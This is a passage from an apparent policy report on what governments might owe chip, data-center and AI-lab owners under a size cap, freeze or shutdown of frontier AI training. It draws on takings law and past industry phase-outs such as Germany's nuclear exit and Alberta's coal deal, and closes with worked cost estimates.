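Frank Michelman had answered arguments of this kind in *Property, Utility, and Fairness* (1967), almost two decades before Kaplow's article. He pointed out that an uncompensated loss does further harm because the victims feel mistreated, others fear they will be next, and people invest and work less as a result. Michelman called these effects demoralization costs and compared them with settlement costs, the time and money needed to compensate everyone in a similar position. He argued that the government should compensate owners if demoralization costs exceed settlement costs, and otherwise leave the losses where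 they fall. If each of these costs exceeds the measure's benefits, the government should drop the measure.

His test gives a different reason to separate hardware from shares. A few thousand owners hold most AI chips and data centers, so a government could settle their claims without an enormous bureaucracy. Nvidia and the hyperscalers have millions of direct and indirect shareholders who bought at different prices, and most already expect prices to fall sometimes.

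The size of a limit's demoralization costs is less clear. Discouraging investment in frontier training is the purpose of the limit, so that should not count. The harm would come from companies that stop building power plants or developing drugs because they fear a government might ban those next. This effect may be small if investors see AI as a special case, with dangers that its own executives describe in public, but it could be very large if they see a legislature destroying a trillion-dollar industry on weak evidence.

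### Chips bought after a warning

Suppose a neocloud buys accelerators in January 2027 and a freeze prevents it from installing them in 2028. By the time it ordered, Sanders and Casar had introduced their bill, Amodei and Altman had publicly called for limits, and Quinn Emanuel had told investors that governments might change the rules. The second premise still holds, because the neocloud spent the money. But it can hardly claim it didn't know the activity might become illegal, and compensating it would encourage the overbuilding that Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro describe. Michelman's concern is also weaker, since investors are less likely to feel betrayed when someone loses money after ignoring a warning.

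Courts would give some weight to the warning that a proposed limit gives investors, but it would not settle the case. In *Palazzolo v. Rhode Island* (2001), the Supreme Court held that a landowner could still bring a claim over a rule that existed before he acquired the property. If an existing rule does not automatically defeat a claim, a proposal cannot either. Courts would consider the proposal under the second *Penn Central* factor, interference with investment-backed expectations, and a tribunal hearing a treaty claim would also consider what the investor knew.

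The hardest question is which warnings should count against an owner's claim. In March 2023 thousands of people, including Musk, signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Owners have bought most of the world's AI chips since then, so if that letter was a sufficient warning, almost nobody would qualify for compensation. Critics of any industry could also cancel its property rights by publishing letters. Most bills in Congress fail, and Nvidia's shares reached a record a few weeks after Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, so investors evidently did not consider it a serious threat.

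A government's own formal proposal would be a clearer cutoff. But if the government announced the cutoff in advance, companies would rush to buy before the deadline, as the overbuilding argument predicts. It would do better to pay only for chips that owners had bought or ordered by the day of the announcement. A neocloud that signed a binding order in 2026 and received the chips after the announcement should still qualify, because it could no longer avoid the cost. A speculator who bought used chips cheaply after the announcement should not qualify, though the original owner might reasonably ask the government to cover the loss on that sale.

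## What past phase-outs paid for

Governments that closed down an industry have often paid for its existing plants, and sometimes for the profits those plants would still have earned. In none of the cases below did a government pay for future growth. The common claim that phase-outs compensate owners for physical assets but rarely for expected gains is therefore only partly right. Governments have paid for expected profits when they had promised them or needed the owners' cooperation. Other owners have received part of what they spent, a few years' notice, or nothing.

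### Germany's promises to its nuclear industry

In 2002 Germany decided to give up nuclear power. It gave each reactor an allowance of electricity that it could still produce, based on a working life of 32 years, but no closing date. Companies could transfer unused allowances, mostly from older reactors to newer ones. In late 2010 a new government raised the allowances enough to keep each reactor running for about 12 more years. In March 2011 three reactors melted down at Fukushima in Japan. By August a new German law had canceled the increase and set closing dates, the last at the end of 2022.

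E.ON, RWE and Vattenfall, which belongs to the Swedish state, challenged the law. Germany's constitutional court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht, upheld most of it in its *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016). The state had not expropriated the reactors, because expropriation under German law requires the state to acquire property for itself or for someone else. Compensation was therefore not automatic. But any restriction on the use of property must be proportionate, and some are proportionate only if the state pays some compensation.

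The canceled extension was by far the largest loss. It covered more than 1,804 terawatt-hours (TWh, or million megawatt-hours), almost twice what the reactors still had left from 2002. The court held that the state owed the owners nothing for it, because parliament had granted the extra output for reasons of energy policy, the companies had done nothing to earn it, and they had had only a few months to get used to it. The court also held that parliament could act even though Fukushima had revealed no new danger in German reactors, since it may respond when the public becomes less willing to accept the risks of a hazardous technology. A government that limited AI after an accident in another country could make the same argument.

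The 2002 allowances had much stronger protection. Parliament had granted them so that owners could recover their investment and make an adequate profit before the phase-out ended their business. Under the new closing dates, Vattenfall and RWE could no longer use 81 to 88 TWh of these allowances in their own reactors, while their competitors E.ON and EnBW had capacity to spare. The court protected the owners' expectation of profit because the state had made it part of a deal, and ruled that the state could not impose this loss without some form of settlement.

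The court also held that owners were entitled to a settlement for investments they had made to keep their reactors running longer between 28 October 2010, when parliament voted for the extension, and 16 March 2011, when the government announced a moratorium. Owners who had invested earlier, relying on the coalition's plans or the bill, had done so at their own risk.

The judges added that a formal bill can weaken an owner's trust in the law it would change. On that reasoning, a neocloud that bought chips in Germany after the government had introduced a bill to limit training would have a weak claim to compensation. The ruling also barred an owner who received money for lost output from claiming again for what it had spent to produce that output. Similarly, the owner of an AI cluster should not receive both the cluster's lost rent and its purchase price.

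### The settlement of 2021

The court left the amounts to parliament and said that payments did not have to match the full value of the loss. Parliament's first attempt, in 2018, would have paid only for allowances that the owners had neither used nor sold by the end of 2022. Parliament expected this to cost in the high hundreds of millions of euros, according to Vattenfall's (2021) comments on the later bill. But the 2018 law never took effect and would not have repaired the breach if it had, according to the Bundesverfassungsgericht's *The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act* (2020).

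The government then negotiated. The environment ministry summarized the result in BMU's *Wesentliche Ergebnisse der Gespräche mit den EVU*:

| Company | For lost output | For devalued investments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vattenfall | €1,425 million | – | €1,425 million |
| RWE | €860 million | €20 million | €880 million |
| EnBW | – | €80 million | €80 million |
| E.ON | – | €42.5 million | €42.5 million |
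| Total | €2,285 million | €142.5 million | €2,428 million |

About 94% of the settlement was for lost output, at €33.22 per megawatt-hour. BMU (2021) explained the calculation to a parliamentary committee. Officials took market prices for electricity, subtracted the costs of an actual reactor and discounted the yearly surpluses to a present value. This gave an after-tax profit of €23.25 per megawatt-hour, which they divided by 0.7 to allow for a 30% tax on the payment. Most of the settlement therefore compensated expected profit, contrary to the claim that phase-outs pay only for physical assets.

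Yet the government compensated owners for very little of the profit they had once expected. The settlement covered 74 TWh, about 4% of the output that the 2011 law had stranded. Compensating them for the canceled extension at €33.22 per megawatt-hour would have cost another €60 billion. The extension was worth less than that, because much of the electricity would not have been generated for decades, but it was still worth many times more than the settlement.

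Vattenfall had claimed €4.7 billion in international arbitration, according to *Vattenfall v. Germany (II)*, a case record from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. The government's €1.425 billion was 30% of that. The companies had applied for about €280 million for devalued investments and received 51% of it. Clean Energy Wire's *German govt decides amended nuclear law, settles disputes with plant operators* quotes the environment minister, Svenja Schulze, calling the price "significantly lower" than the original demands. The price was also more than twice the expected cost of the 2018 law.

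Part of the payment was for ending the litigation, as all four companies dropped their lawsuits and gave up the right to bring new ones. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Achtzehnten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Atomgesetzes* (2021), the bill that put the settlement into law, warned that any scheme without the companies' agreement would probably end up in court again. BMU maintained that the arbitration had not influenced the amount, but by April 2021 the case had cost Germany €25.5 million, including €8.8 million for forensic accountants.

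The settlement also shows how a phase-out can depress resale prices. E.ON bought 13 TWh of Vattenfall's allowances for €13.92 per megawatt-hour, 42% of the agreed value, and the government paid Vattenfall the difference. E.ON and EnBW were the only likely buyers, and the court had observed that they could largely set the price. If a limit on AI left only a few approved buyers for used clusters, resale prices would fall in the same way, and owners entitled to compensation could claim more.

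### Alberta's coal plants

In November 2016, before any court could rule, the Canadian province of Alberta negotiated a deal to pay three power companies to stop burning coal by the end of 2030. The International Institute for Sustainable Development puts the total at C$1.36 billion over 14 years, or C$1.1 billion in 2016 dollars. The money came from other industrial polluters through the province's carbon price.

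According to *Alberta inks $1.36bn deal with three firms to shut down coal plants*, Alberta's payments of C$97 million a year covered only six of the province's 18 coal plants. The other 12 were due to close or convert to natural gas before 2030 anyway. Alberta used the expected closure dates as a baseline and paid only for the operating years that its own policy took away.

The province described the payments as covering investments that had lost value, reports Capkun (2016), in *$1.1 billion in off-coal transition payments for ATCO, Capital and TransAlta*. Capital Power, which received more than half of the money, used similar terms. It would get C$52.4 million a year for capital it had invested in plants that would be stranded at the end of 2030, according to Lock, in *Capital Power reaches agreement with the Government of Alberta*. Neither description mentions lost profit. The formula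 is usually reported to be each plant's net book value, reduced in proportion to the years it could still burn coal:

> payment = net book value × (years lost after 2030 ÷ years of life left)

If a plant had a book value of C$600 million in 2016 and 40 years left (the numbers are invented), and it lost the last 26 of those years, its owner would receive 26/40 of C$600 million, or C$390 million. This equals the plant's remaining book value at the end of 2030 under straight-line depreciation. The payment would cover the money the owner could not recover before the plant closed, but none of the further profit it hoped to make.

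The formula is easy to check and hard to inflate because the owners' accountants had set the book values before negotiations began. But it ignores what a plant can still earn. By 2024, six years before the deadline, the owners had converted all six plants to gas, and they kept using many of the same turbines and power lines. If the reported formula is right, Alberta paid for equipment that kept its value, so to that extent the companies received more than the stranded value. But the payment did not shrink when an owner found a new use for its plant, so owners had good reason to look for one. A government that subtracted a cluster's inference revenue from its owner's compensation would weaken that incentive.

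The province valued its payments of C$97 million a year for 14 years at C$1.1 billion, which implies a discount rate of around 3%, close to what a government pays to borrow. To a company that discounts at 8%, the same payments are worth only about C$800 million.

Besides the closures, the province's money secured a promise from Capital Power to stay in Alberta's electricity market and support the communities around its plants until 2030. The same round of talks settled a dispute over power contracts. IISD credits the payments and the programs for workers with winning support from unexpected groups, including labor unions. Westmoreland, an American company whose mines supplied coal to some of the plants, received no transition payment and failed to win one in arbitration. Nvidia and its suppliers would be in Westmoreland's position if a government compensated only the owners of clusters.

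### Germany's coal: forgone profits and auctions

Germany's 2020 coal exit law promised €4.35 billion to the two main companies that burn lignite, a soft and very polluting coal. RWE was to get €2.6 billion and LEAG €1.75 billion. RWE had estimated its loss at about €3.5 billion, so the promised payment would cover about 74% of it.

These payments needed approval from the European Commission, which prevents governments in the European Union from favoring particular companies with public money. The Commission opened an investigation in 2021 because it doubted that Germany should compensate for profits projected so far into the future, and it questioned the extra mining costs that Germany had included. In December 2023 it approved RWE's payment, after Germany had moved the company's exit forward to 2030 and new calculations had put the forgone profits above €2.6 billion. In effect, the payment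 could not exceed the forgone profits, because any excess would have been a subsidy.

Under a 2024 agreement in principle, LEAG would get €1.2 billion for costs such as restoring mines and supporting workers, and up to €550 million more only if its plants would have stayed profitable without the early exit. Officials can check that profitability later, because electricity and carbon permits will still have market prices after the plants close. This avoids much of the argument about what the plants would have earned. The same method would work badly for AI, because a worldwide freeze would change the rent of every chip and leave no unaffected market to observe.

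Owners of hard-coal plants bid in auctions for payments to close them. The maximum payment per megawatt fell over time, and the law allowed the government to order later closures without paying. In the first round, in December 2020, owners agreed to close 4.8 gigawatts for €317 million, or about €66,000 per megawatt, when the maximum was €165,000.

One of the winners was Vattenfall's plant at Moorburg in Hamburg, which had cost about €3 billion and opened only in 2015. Vattenfall can have received at most €264 million for the plant's roughly 1,600 megawatts, less than a tenth of the construction cost. It accepted because the plant was losing money and waiting might have brought less. The plant's book value would have been a very poor guide to how much Vattenfall would accept. AI companies in a slump might also accept far less than they had spent if they believed the offer would get worse.

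### Notice instead of money

The Netherlands mainly gave coal plant owners time to adapt instead of money. A 2019 law bans coal in power plants but lets the newest ones, which had opened only a few years earlier, keep burning it until 2030. RWE claimed €1.4 billion in arbitration for its plant at Eemshaven and later withdrew the case. In 2022 a district court in The Hague rejected claims by RWE and another German owner, Uniper. The court found that the companies had long been able to foresee measures against emissions, had years to adapt, and could switch to other fuels such as biomass.

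The owners who had ten years' notice got no money. The government did pay Vattenfall €52.5 million in compensation for Hemweg, an older plant in Amsterdam that had to close at the end of 2019 with almost no notice.

In 2021 the Dutch government also offered the owner of the Onyx coal plant in Rotterdam about €212 million to close it well before 2030. The owner backed out the next year, when the energy crisis had made coal power very profitable. Unlike a ban, a voluntary offer has to keep up with what the owner could earn by staying open, and rents for AI chips have recently moved even faster than electricity prices.

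American Prohibition was harsher. The Eighteenth Amendment banned the manufacture and sale of alcoholic drinks from January 1920, one year after its ratification, and provided no compensation. Some brewers survived by making malt syrup, ice cream or nearly alcohol-free beer, but a distillery had few other uses. Three decades earlier, the Supreme Court had rejected Peter Mugler's claim over a state ban, so brewers had little hope in court. They also had little political support left. Most states had already adopted bans, and the First World War had turned many voters against an industry in which German-American families were prominent.

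### Pub licenses and tobacco quotas

British publicans did much better, although their legal position was no stronger. By 1900 many reformers thought England had too many pubs. A license lasted one year, and the country's highest court had confirmed in 1891 that magistrates could refuse to renew it. The Licensing Act of 1904 nevertheless compensated owners who lost a license only because their neighborhood had too many pubs. They received the difference between the value of the premises with the license and without it.

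This is almost the same as this report's definition of stranded value, and it included expected profit because a buyer pays more for a building that can sell beer. The brewing trade was influential in the governing Conservative party, which helps explain why Parliament was so generous. The remaining pubs, which gained customers when a competitor closed, funded the compensation through a levy, so taxpayers did not have to. A tax on chip owners who gained from a freeze would work in much the same way.

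Starting in the 1930s, the US government supported tobacco prices by limiting how much each farm could sell. These quotas became valuable property that people could rent out, inherit or sell along with the land. In 2004 Congress abolished them. It gave quota owners $7 for each pound of their 2002 quota and active growers $3 per pound, spread over ten years. Tobacco manufacturers and importers financed the payments, which totaled about $10 billion.

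The buyout paid for a right to extra profit that existed only because the government had restricted competition. No physical asset lost its use, and farmers could grow as much tobacco as they liked. The government had cut quotas by about half in the years before the buyout without compensating anyone, so property law does not explain the payment. Unlike those annual cuts, abolishing the quotas needed votes in Congress from tobacco states. As in Alberta, spreading the payments helped limit the cost. Ten annual payments of 70 cents are worth about $4.70 at a discount rate of 8%, a third less than the advertised $7.

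An AI company would have a comparable entitlement if a limit itself created one. If a freeze allocated permits for large clusters, for example, the permits would become valuable, their owners would borrow against them, and a later government that wanted a shutdown might have to buy them back. Germany had to pay for similar entitlements when it shortened a phase-out whose terms it had already negotiated.

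### Paying for cooperation

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. Developing countries were reluctant to join without help, so in 1990 richer countries set up a fund to cover the developing countries' additional costs. In 1999 the fund agreed to pay China $150 million and India $82 million to end their CFC production. The payments came to between $3 and $4 per kilogram of yearly output.

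It is not entirely clear whether these sums included lost profit. The fund's list of eligible costs does not mention profit, but it includes "premature retirement or enforced idleness" of factories, and an idle factory is hard to value without considering what it would have earned. The agreements set a negotiated national total, so the amounts cannot be used to separate payment for equipment from payment for earnings. The fund discouraged overbuilding by refusing to pay for converting capacity that companies had installed after 25 July 1995.

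Producers in rich countries received nothing from the fund, but they did not necessarily lose. The United States gave existing manufacturers free allowances to make a shrinking amount of CFCs. As supply fell, prices rose, and companies such as DuPont could also sell the substitutes. Congress considered the gains large enough to tax, and from 1990 charged $1.37 per pound on the most common CFCs. A cap on chip production might similarly enrich Nvidia if the company could still raise prices.

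Britain's abolition of slavery is the starkest exception to the claim that governments pay only for physical assets. The act of 1833 set aside £20 million, about 40% of a year's government spending, for the owners of some 800,000 enslaved people in British colonies, and nothing for the enslaved people themselves. Commissioners used sales in each colony between 1822 and 1830 to estimate the total market value of the enslaved people at about £45 million, so the £20 million covered 44% of it.

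Such a price was only an estimate of the profit an owner could extract from another person's labor for life. The law also forced most of the people it freed to keep working for their former owners without pay for up to six years. This "apprenticeship" ended early, in 1838, but the economic historians Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman estimated that its full term would have been worth almost as much to owners as the cash. By that estimate, the cash and the full term of unpaid labor together would have come close to the market value.

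Owners obtained these terms because they had power. Many sat in Parliament or had relatives there, London merchants held mortgages on the plantations, and the government wanted colonial assemblies to pass the local laws needed to carry out abolition. It withheld each colony's share of the money until its assembly did so. The payment shows that a government can end up paying for expected profit, even from an activity it considers a grave wrong, when it thinks it cannot act without the people who profit. The size of the payment is not evidence of what the owners deserved, and it would be a very poor argument for giving AI companies market value.

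### The payments compared

| Measure | Loss claimed or estimated | Paid | Basis of payment | Paid ÷ claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German nuclear exit: Vattenfall's allowances | €4.7 billion | €1.425 billion | Expected profit | 30% |
| German nuclear exit: investments for the extension | €280 million | €142.5 million | Money spent | 51% |
| German nuclear exit: canceled extension | 1,804 TWh of output | Nothing | – | 0% |
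| Alberta coal exit | No public claim | C$1.36 billion over 14 years | Reportedly net book value | – |
| German lignite: RWE | €3.5 billion | €2.6 billion | Forgone profit as a ceiling | 74% |
| Dutch coal ban: RWE | €1.4 billion | Nothing | Ten years' notice | 0% |
| Prohibition | No overall claim | Nothing | One year's notice | 0% |
| English pub licenses | Set case by case | Full loss of value, in principle | Market value with and without a license | Near 100%, in principle |
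| US tobacco quotas | No overall claim | About $10 billion over 10 years | Fixed sum per pound of quota | – |
| CFC production in China and India | Negotiated | $232 million | Cost of closure | – |
| British abolition of slavery | £45 million | £20 million, plus forced labor | Market prices, 1822–1830 | 44% in cash |

The ratios are not directly comparable. RWE's €3.5 billion was a company's public estimate, while Britain's £45 million came from official commissioners. Vattenfall's €4.7 billion was a demand in a lawsuit, and a litigant has reason to ask for as much as it can defend. If a government planned to pay AI companies 30% of their claims because Germany did, the companies would soon claim more.

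The sample is also biased toward phase-outs that went ahead. If owners wanted more than a government was willing to pay, the government may have dropped the plan, so no payment would appear in any table.

### How AI differs from coal and nuclear power

Notice is worth much more to the owner of a chip than to the owner of a power plant, because chips have shorter working lives. The Dutch coal phase-out gave ten years' notice and still took away most of the newest plants' remaining life, but ten years would outlast any accelerator now in service. At March 2026 rental prices, an H100 bought in mid-2024 could earn its remaining book value in about a year. A short grace period could therefore replace much of the compensation for chips, though much less of it for buildings and long power contracts. A coal plant does roughly the same harm in each year of notice, but developers would keep training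 during a grace period, and one of them might use a single extra year to build the system the limit was meant to prevent.

Short asset lives also make slow compensation more dangerous. Germany's nuclear companies waited ten years for their settlement and survived on other business. A neocloud with five-year loans would go bankrupt long before then, and its lenders or a firm that buys legal claims would collect the compensation.

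The reference date matters far more when an industry grows as fast as AI. Commissioners in 1833 could average prices over nine years, and Congress could use tobacco quotas from two years earlier, because those industries changed slowly. The world's AI computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. If a government paid a fixed sum for each unit of capacity, setting the cutoff 12 months later would multiply the bill by about the same factor. Averaging past share prices would hardly be better, since Nvidia lost about 40% of its market value between its record close in October and 4 December 2026.

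AI differs from these industries mainly in how much of its value lies in the future. A coal company's main asset is an existing plant, so a payment based on book value can cover much of its loss. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power, and more than half of their value depends on growth. Under Alberta's formula, they would get almost nothing. Germany's formula, which counted profit, would help them only if a government had promised them a set amount of future training, as Germany had promised reactor owners a set amount of electricity. Without such a promise, their expected profits would be like the 1,804 TWh for which Germany paid nothing. To get more, the labs would have to be as indispensable as the tobacco states were in Congress, perhaps because inspectors needed their engineers or a treaty could not pass over their opposition.

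## A worked estimate of the bill under three kinds of limit

A strict size cap would strand roughly $1.6 trillion to $2.1 trillion in value, a freeze $3.2 trillion to $5.9 trillion, and a shutdown $6.6 trillion to $7.8 trillion. Governments would probably pay for only a small part of that. They would pay at most about $140 billion for a size cap, $600 billion for a freeze and $1.5 trillion for a shutdown, and they might pay nothing for a cap or a freeze. The share is small because most of the loss is growth value, which courts do not protect and governments have rarely bought out.

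These figures assume a worldwide limit that takes effect at the start of February 2027. Each range runs from a case where every input is favorable to one where every input is unfavorable, so the true figure is unlikely to be at either end.

### What each limit would strand

Each loss in the table, in billions of dollars, is the value of one kind of asset multiplied by the share its owners would lose. A dagger marks a judgment made without direct evidence.

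| | Size cap | Freeze | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware, low | 475 × 1% = 5 | 475 × 0% = 0 | 475 × 90%† = 428 |
| Hardware, high | 750 × 14% = 105 | 750 × 55% = 413 | 750 × 100% = 750 |
| Buildings, low | 340 × 0% = 0 | 340 × 0% = 0 | 340 × 30%† = 102 |
| Buildings, high | 540 × 2% = 11 | 128 × 50%† = 64 | 540 × 70%† = 378 |
| Contracts, low | 0 | 0 | 34† + 25† = 59 |
| Contracts, high | 0 | 20 + 38† = 58 | 116† + 51† = 167 |
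| Growth value, low | 1,600 + 0 = 1,600 | 1,600 + 1,600 = 3,200 | 2,940† + 3,100 = 6,040 |
| Growth value, high | 1,930 + 90 = 2,020 | 2,800 + 2,600 = 5,400 | 3,270 + 3,200 = 6,470 |
| **Total, low** | **1,605** | **3,200** | **6,629** |
| **Total, high** | **2,136** | **5,935** | **7,765** |

*Hardware* means chips, servers and networking gear at book value. The $475 billion figure is based on machines lasting three years and chips from Nvidia's rivals being cheap, and the $750 billion figure on machines lasting six years and rival chips being more expensive. For a size cap, the two percentages are the share of value that a chip with four years left loses if its earnings fall by 3% or by 55% for one year. The high case for a freeze makes the 55% fall permanent, because demand for permitted work might stagnate once models stop improving. In the low case for a freeze, old chips might gain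 value, but the table uses zero because one owner's gain does not compensate another for a loss. The 90% figure for a shutdown allows for some small clusters escaping the order.

*Buildings* include power and cooling equipment. The high value adds $128 billion for unfinished sites, assuming that half of what the four hyperscalers spent on buildings in 2026 went to sites still under construction†. A size cap might leave sites waiting four months for chips, which is about 2% of their 15-year life. A freeze that allows replacements would keep finished sites full but strand unfinished ones.

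In each sum for *Contracts*, the first number is for power and the second is for parts. On the contract terms used earlier, owners would lose $67 billion on take-or-pay power if 30 gigawatts of data centers closed. The low case for a shutdown assumes that only half of those data centers have such contracts. The high case adds nine gigawatts for unfinished sites and assumes that the resale price of power drops from $50 to $40 per megawatt-hour. For parts, Nvidia owes its suppliers $203 billion for the year from February 2027, and the high case assumes that three months' worth, $51 billion, is already made and useless. Under a freeze, replacement chips could use about a quarter of those parts. The low case for a shutdown assumes that half of them can be sold to other buyers.

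*Growth value* is the sum of the losses to OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia. Under a size cap, the two labs lose 49% to 59% of their combined value of $3.27 trillion, and Nvidia loses at most four months of profit. The labs' range extends Anthropic's estimate to OpenAI. These losses assume a cap near the 10²⁴ operations that Scher and colleagues propose. A cap far above today's largest runs would cost the labs much less at first. Under a shutdown, the row also includes the labs' present business, which would end too.

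The growth row is calculated for a permanent limit, but under most proposals the limit would eventually end, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), because a permanent ban would prevent AI's benefits as well as its dangers. If a freeze ended after two years and growth resumed where it had stopped, investors would lose only the cost of waiting. At discount rates of 8% to 10%, this loss would be 14% to 17% of growth value, or $0.8 trillion to $0.9 trillion instead of $5.4 trillion. With a 30-year freeze, they would lose 90% to 94%.

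### Why market values and assets are never added

A company's market value already includes its hardware and contracts, so an estimate can count the fall in its shares or the loss on its assets, but not both. Suppose a cloud company's shares fall by $300 billion, of which $100 billion reflects lost value in its computing clusters and $200 billion reflects lost growth. Its owners have lost $300 billion. Adding the loss on the clusters to the fall in the shares would count $100 billion twice and give a total of $400 billion.

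For this reason the growth row contains only Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Nvidia sells its chips and the two labs rent theirs, so they own very little of the equipment in the first two rows. For the hyperscalers, the table counts equipment but leaves out the loss in share value, which could be enormous. In Peter McCluskey's simulation of a two-year pause, hyperscalers are still worth 24% less after a year, a loss of $5.2 trillion that includes the damage to their hardware. Substituting that figure for the hyperscalers' part of the first two rows would nearly double the high total for a freeze, though it depends on his forecast of an extraordinary boom.

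The same rule keeps leases and loans out of the contracts row. When a tenant stops paying for an empty data center, the landlord's loss is already in the buildings row. Epoch AI points out that outside investors own part of some data centers and that others serve as collateral for debt, so two or three parties could each claim the full value of one cluster. A compensation office would need a register of who owns what share. The table still double-counts Nvidia's $30 billion stake in OpenAI, but that is less than 1% of the growth row for a freeze.

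### What governments would pay

The next table multiplies each high value by a payable share. The shares come from court cases and past phase-outs, except the 50% for contracts, which is a guess.

| Highest bill, $ billion | Size cap | Freeze | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 105 × 50% = 53 | 413 × 75% = 310 | 750 × 100% = 750 |
| Buildings | 11 × 50% = 6 | 64 × 75% = 48 | 378 × 100% = 378 |
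| Contracts | 0 | 58 × 50%† = 29 | 167 × 50%† = 84 |
| Growth value | 2,020 × 4% = 81 | 5,400 × 4% = 216 | 6,470 × 4% = 259 |
| **Total** | **140** | **603** | **1,471** |

The lowest bill for a size cap or a freeze is zero, because owners would keep their chips and could go on using them. Peter Mugler got nothing from Kansas when he lost three-quarters of his brewery's value. For a shutdown, the lowest bill is $214 billion, half of the low estimate of hardware losses. A court might award nothing if owners kept their chips, but a government that shut down a whole industry would find it hard to offer a smaller share than Germany, which paid its nuclear companies 51% of what they claimed for devalued investments.

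The 50% compensation rate for hardware and buildings under a size cap comes from the same German payment. The 75% rate under a freeze is close to the share of RWE's estimated loss on its lignite plants that Germany promised to pay. The 100% rate under a shutdown applies if the government collects the chips, because American law then requires it to pay their fair market value. Full payment for buildings is less certain, because an owner who can put the site to another use has only a weak claim.

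American courts may soon say more about unfinished sites. Hill County, Texas, imposed a temporary moratorium on data center development, and the company RCM Hill is suing it for $100 million. RCM Hill says the moratorium made its rights to buy 800 acres worthless, according to K&L Gates' *Machines Fight Back* (2026). The law firm Vorys advises that such claims are stronger when a government keeps extending a temporary ban or uses it as a disguised prohibition. A judge could see a freeze with no end date as a disguised prohibition too.

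The 4% for growth value is the share of stranded output that Germany's nuclear settlement covered. Courts would be unlikely to order this payment. It is part of what a government would pay to get consent, and a government that didn't need consent could subtract $81 billion, $216 billion or $259 billion from the three bills.

### The assumption that matters most

Each row below changes one assumption in the high case and leaves the rest alone, in billions of dollars.

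| Change | Size cap | Freeze | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips keep all their value in permitted use | −53 | −310 | No permitted use |
| Chips last 3 years instead of 6 | −13 | −74 | −180 |
| Hardware valued at March 2026 rents instead of book value | +53 | +310 | +750 |
| No payment for growth value | −81 | −216 | −259 |
| 30% payment for growth value | +525 | +1,404 | +1,682 |

The total depends most on how much of the labs' expected growth value is compensated. Under a freeze, compensating each percentage point of that value costs $54 billion, so raising the share from 4% to 10% adds more than the entire hardware payment. The 30% in the last row is the share of its claim for lost nuclear output that Vattenfall received. The AI labs have no promise like the one Vattenfall had, so they would get that much only if a government needed their cooperation.

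If a government refuses to pay for growth, the value of permitted use becomes the largest uncertainty in a freeze. That value depends partly on what AI can do by then. *The Closing Window* (2026) builds on the draft by Scher and colleagues to propose a regime of training caps and monitored data centers. It would let existing systems keep running because they are not catastrophically dangerous. Once dangerous systems existed, inspectors would also have to monitor inference, and even small clusters able to run those systems would have to move into monitored sites. If owners could not meet those conditions, the freeze would become a shutdown for them, and the bill would rise from $603 billion toward $1,471 billion.

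Because most of the hardware is new, chip life affects the bill far less than the choice between book value and market value. If March 2026 rents lasted until mid-2030, an H100 and its share of a server would be worth about $47,000 at a discount rate of 10%, twice their book value. An American court would award market value, so a government that budgeted for book value could owe double for the chips it collected. If rents slumped before it collected them, it would owe less.

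### Notice, and why new purchases undo it

A government could also cut the bill by announcing the limit early. Suppose a chip lasts *L* years and the limit takes effect *N* years after the announcement. A chip already installed on the day of the announcement then keeps at most this much of its cost:

> value left when the limit takes effect ≤ cost × (1 − N ÷ L)

The formula gives a maximum because most installed chips are not new. With two years' notice, a chip keeps at most 60% of its cost if its life is five years, and at most a third if its life is three.

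With two years' notice, the value of the world's hardware would fall from $750 billion to about $425 billion if machines last six years, or from $570 billion to about $80 billion if they last three. The owners would have used up the difference by running their machines, so nobody would need to compensate them for it.

This works only if companies stop buying. A chip bought halfway through a two-year notice period is one year old when the limit arrives and still has 80% of a five-year life ahead of it. The four largest hyperscalers' equipment and buildings lose about $204 billion of book value a year, and about 93 cents of each dollar spent mid-year is still on the books at year-end. To keep that book value from growing, they would have to spend less than about $218 billion a year, 70% below the $730 billion they are on course to spend in 2026.

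Refusing to compensate new purchases would not stop them all either. At the April 2026 spot price of $4.95 an hour, a B200 bought for $40,000 would pay for itself and its share of the server in about 19 months. With two years' notice, someone who bought one within the first five months could still make a profit before the limit took effect. To stop these purchases, the government would have to restrict new installations from the day of the announcement, which amounts to starting a freeze at once.

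An unannounced delay of a year raises the bill in the same way. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* reports that the four companies plan to spend $232 billion in the last quarter of 2026, an annual rate of about $930 billion. Bank of America thinks hyperscalers could spend up to $1.163 trillion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. Nvidia forecasts $1.3 trillion for five companies, and *Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta*, a German analysis of Nvidia's results, treats that forecast as still on track. The table starts from the four companies' stock of $1.27 trillion and assumes that other companies' stock grows as fast.

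| Spending in 2027 | Stock at end of 2027 | Increase | Added to the highest shutdown bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| $730 billion (same as 2026) | $1.75 trillion | 38% | $425 billion |
| $930 billion (late 2026 rate) | $1.93 trillion | 52% | $590 billion |
| $1,163 billion (Bank of America) | $2.15 trillion | 70% | $785 billion |

Even if spending stops growing, each month of delay adds about $35 billion to the highest bill for a shutdown. Delay adds much less to the bill for a size cap, because owners keep most of the value of what they have bought.

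### Comparison with public budgets and with the risk

The US government spent $7.4 trillion in fiscal year 2026 and ran a deficit of almost $2 trillion, according to Reporter.gr's *Το δημοσιονομικό έλλειμμα των ΗΠΑ εκτινάσσεται σχεδόν στα $2 τρισ*. The table compares the highest bills with that spending and two other yardsticks.

| | Size cap | Freeze | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest bill | $140 billion | $603 billion | $1,471 billion |
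| Share of one year's US federal spending | 2% | 8% | 20% |
| Share of the four hyperscalers' 2026 investment | 19% | 83% | 202% |
| Years of spending at 1% of US GDP | 0.5 | 1.9 | 4.7 |

Governments have considered spending sums of this size for weaker reasons. Before the midterm elections, President Trump promised $5,000 to every adult citizen if Republicans kept control of Congress, a plan that would have cost more than $1 trillion. Investors can also lose this much without any limits on AI. The four hyperscalers lost nearly $900 billion of market value after reporting third-quarter results, about 1.5 times the highest bill for a freeze.

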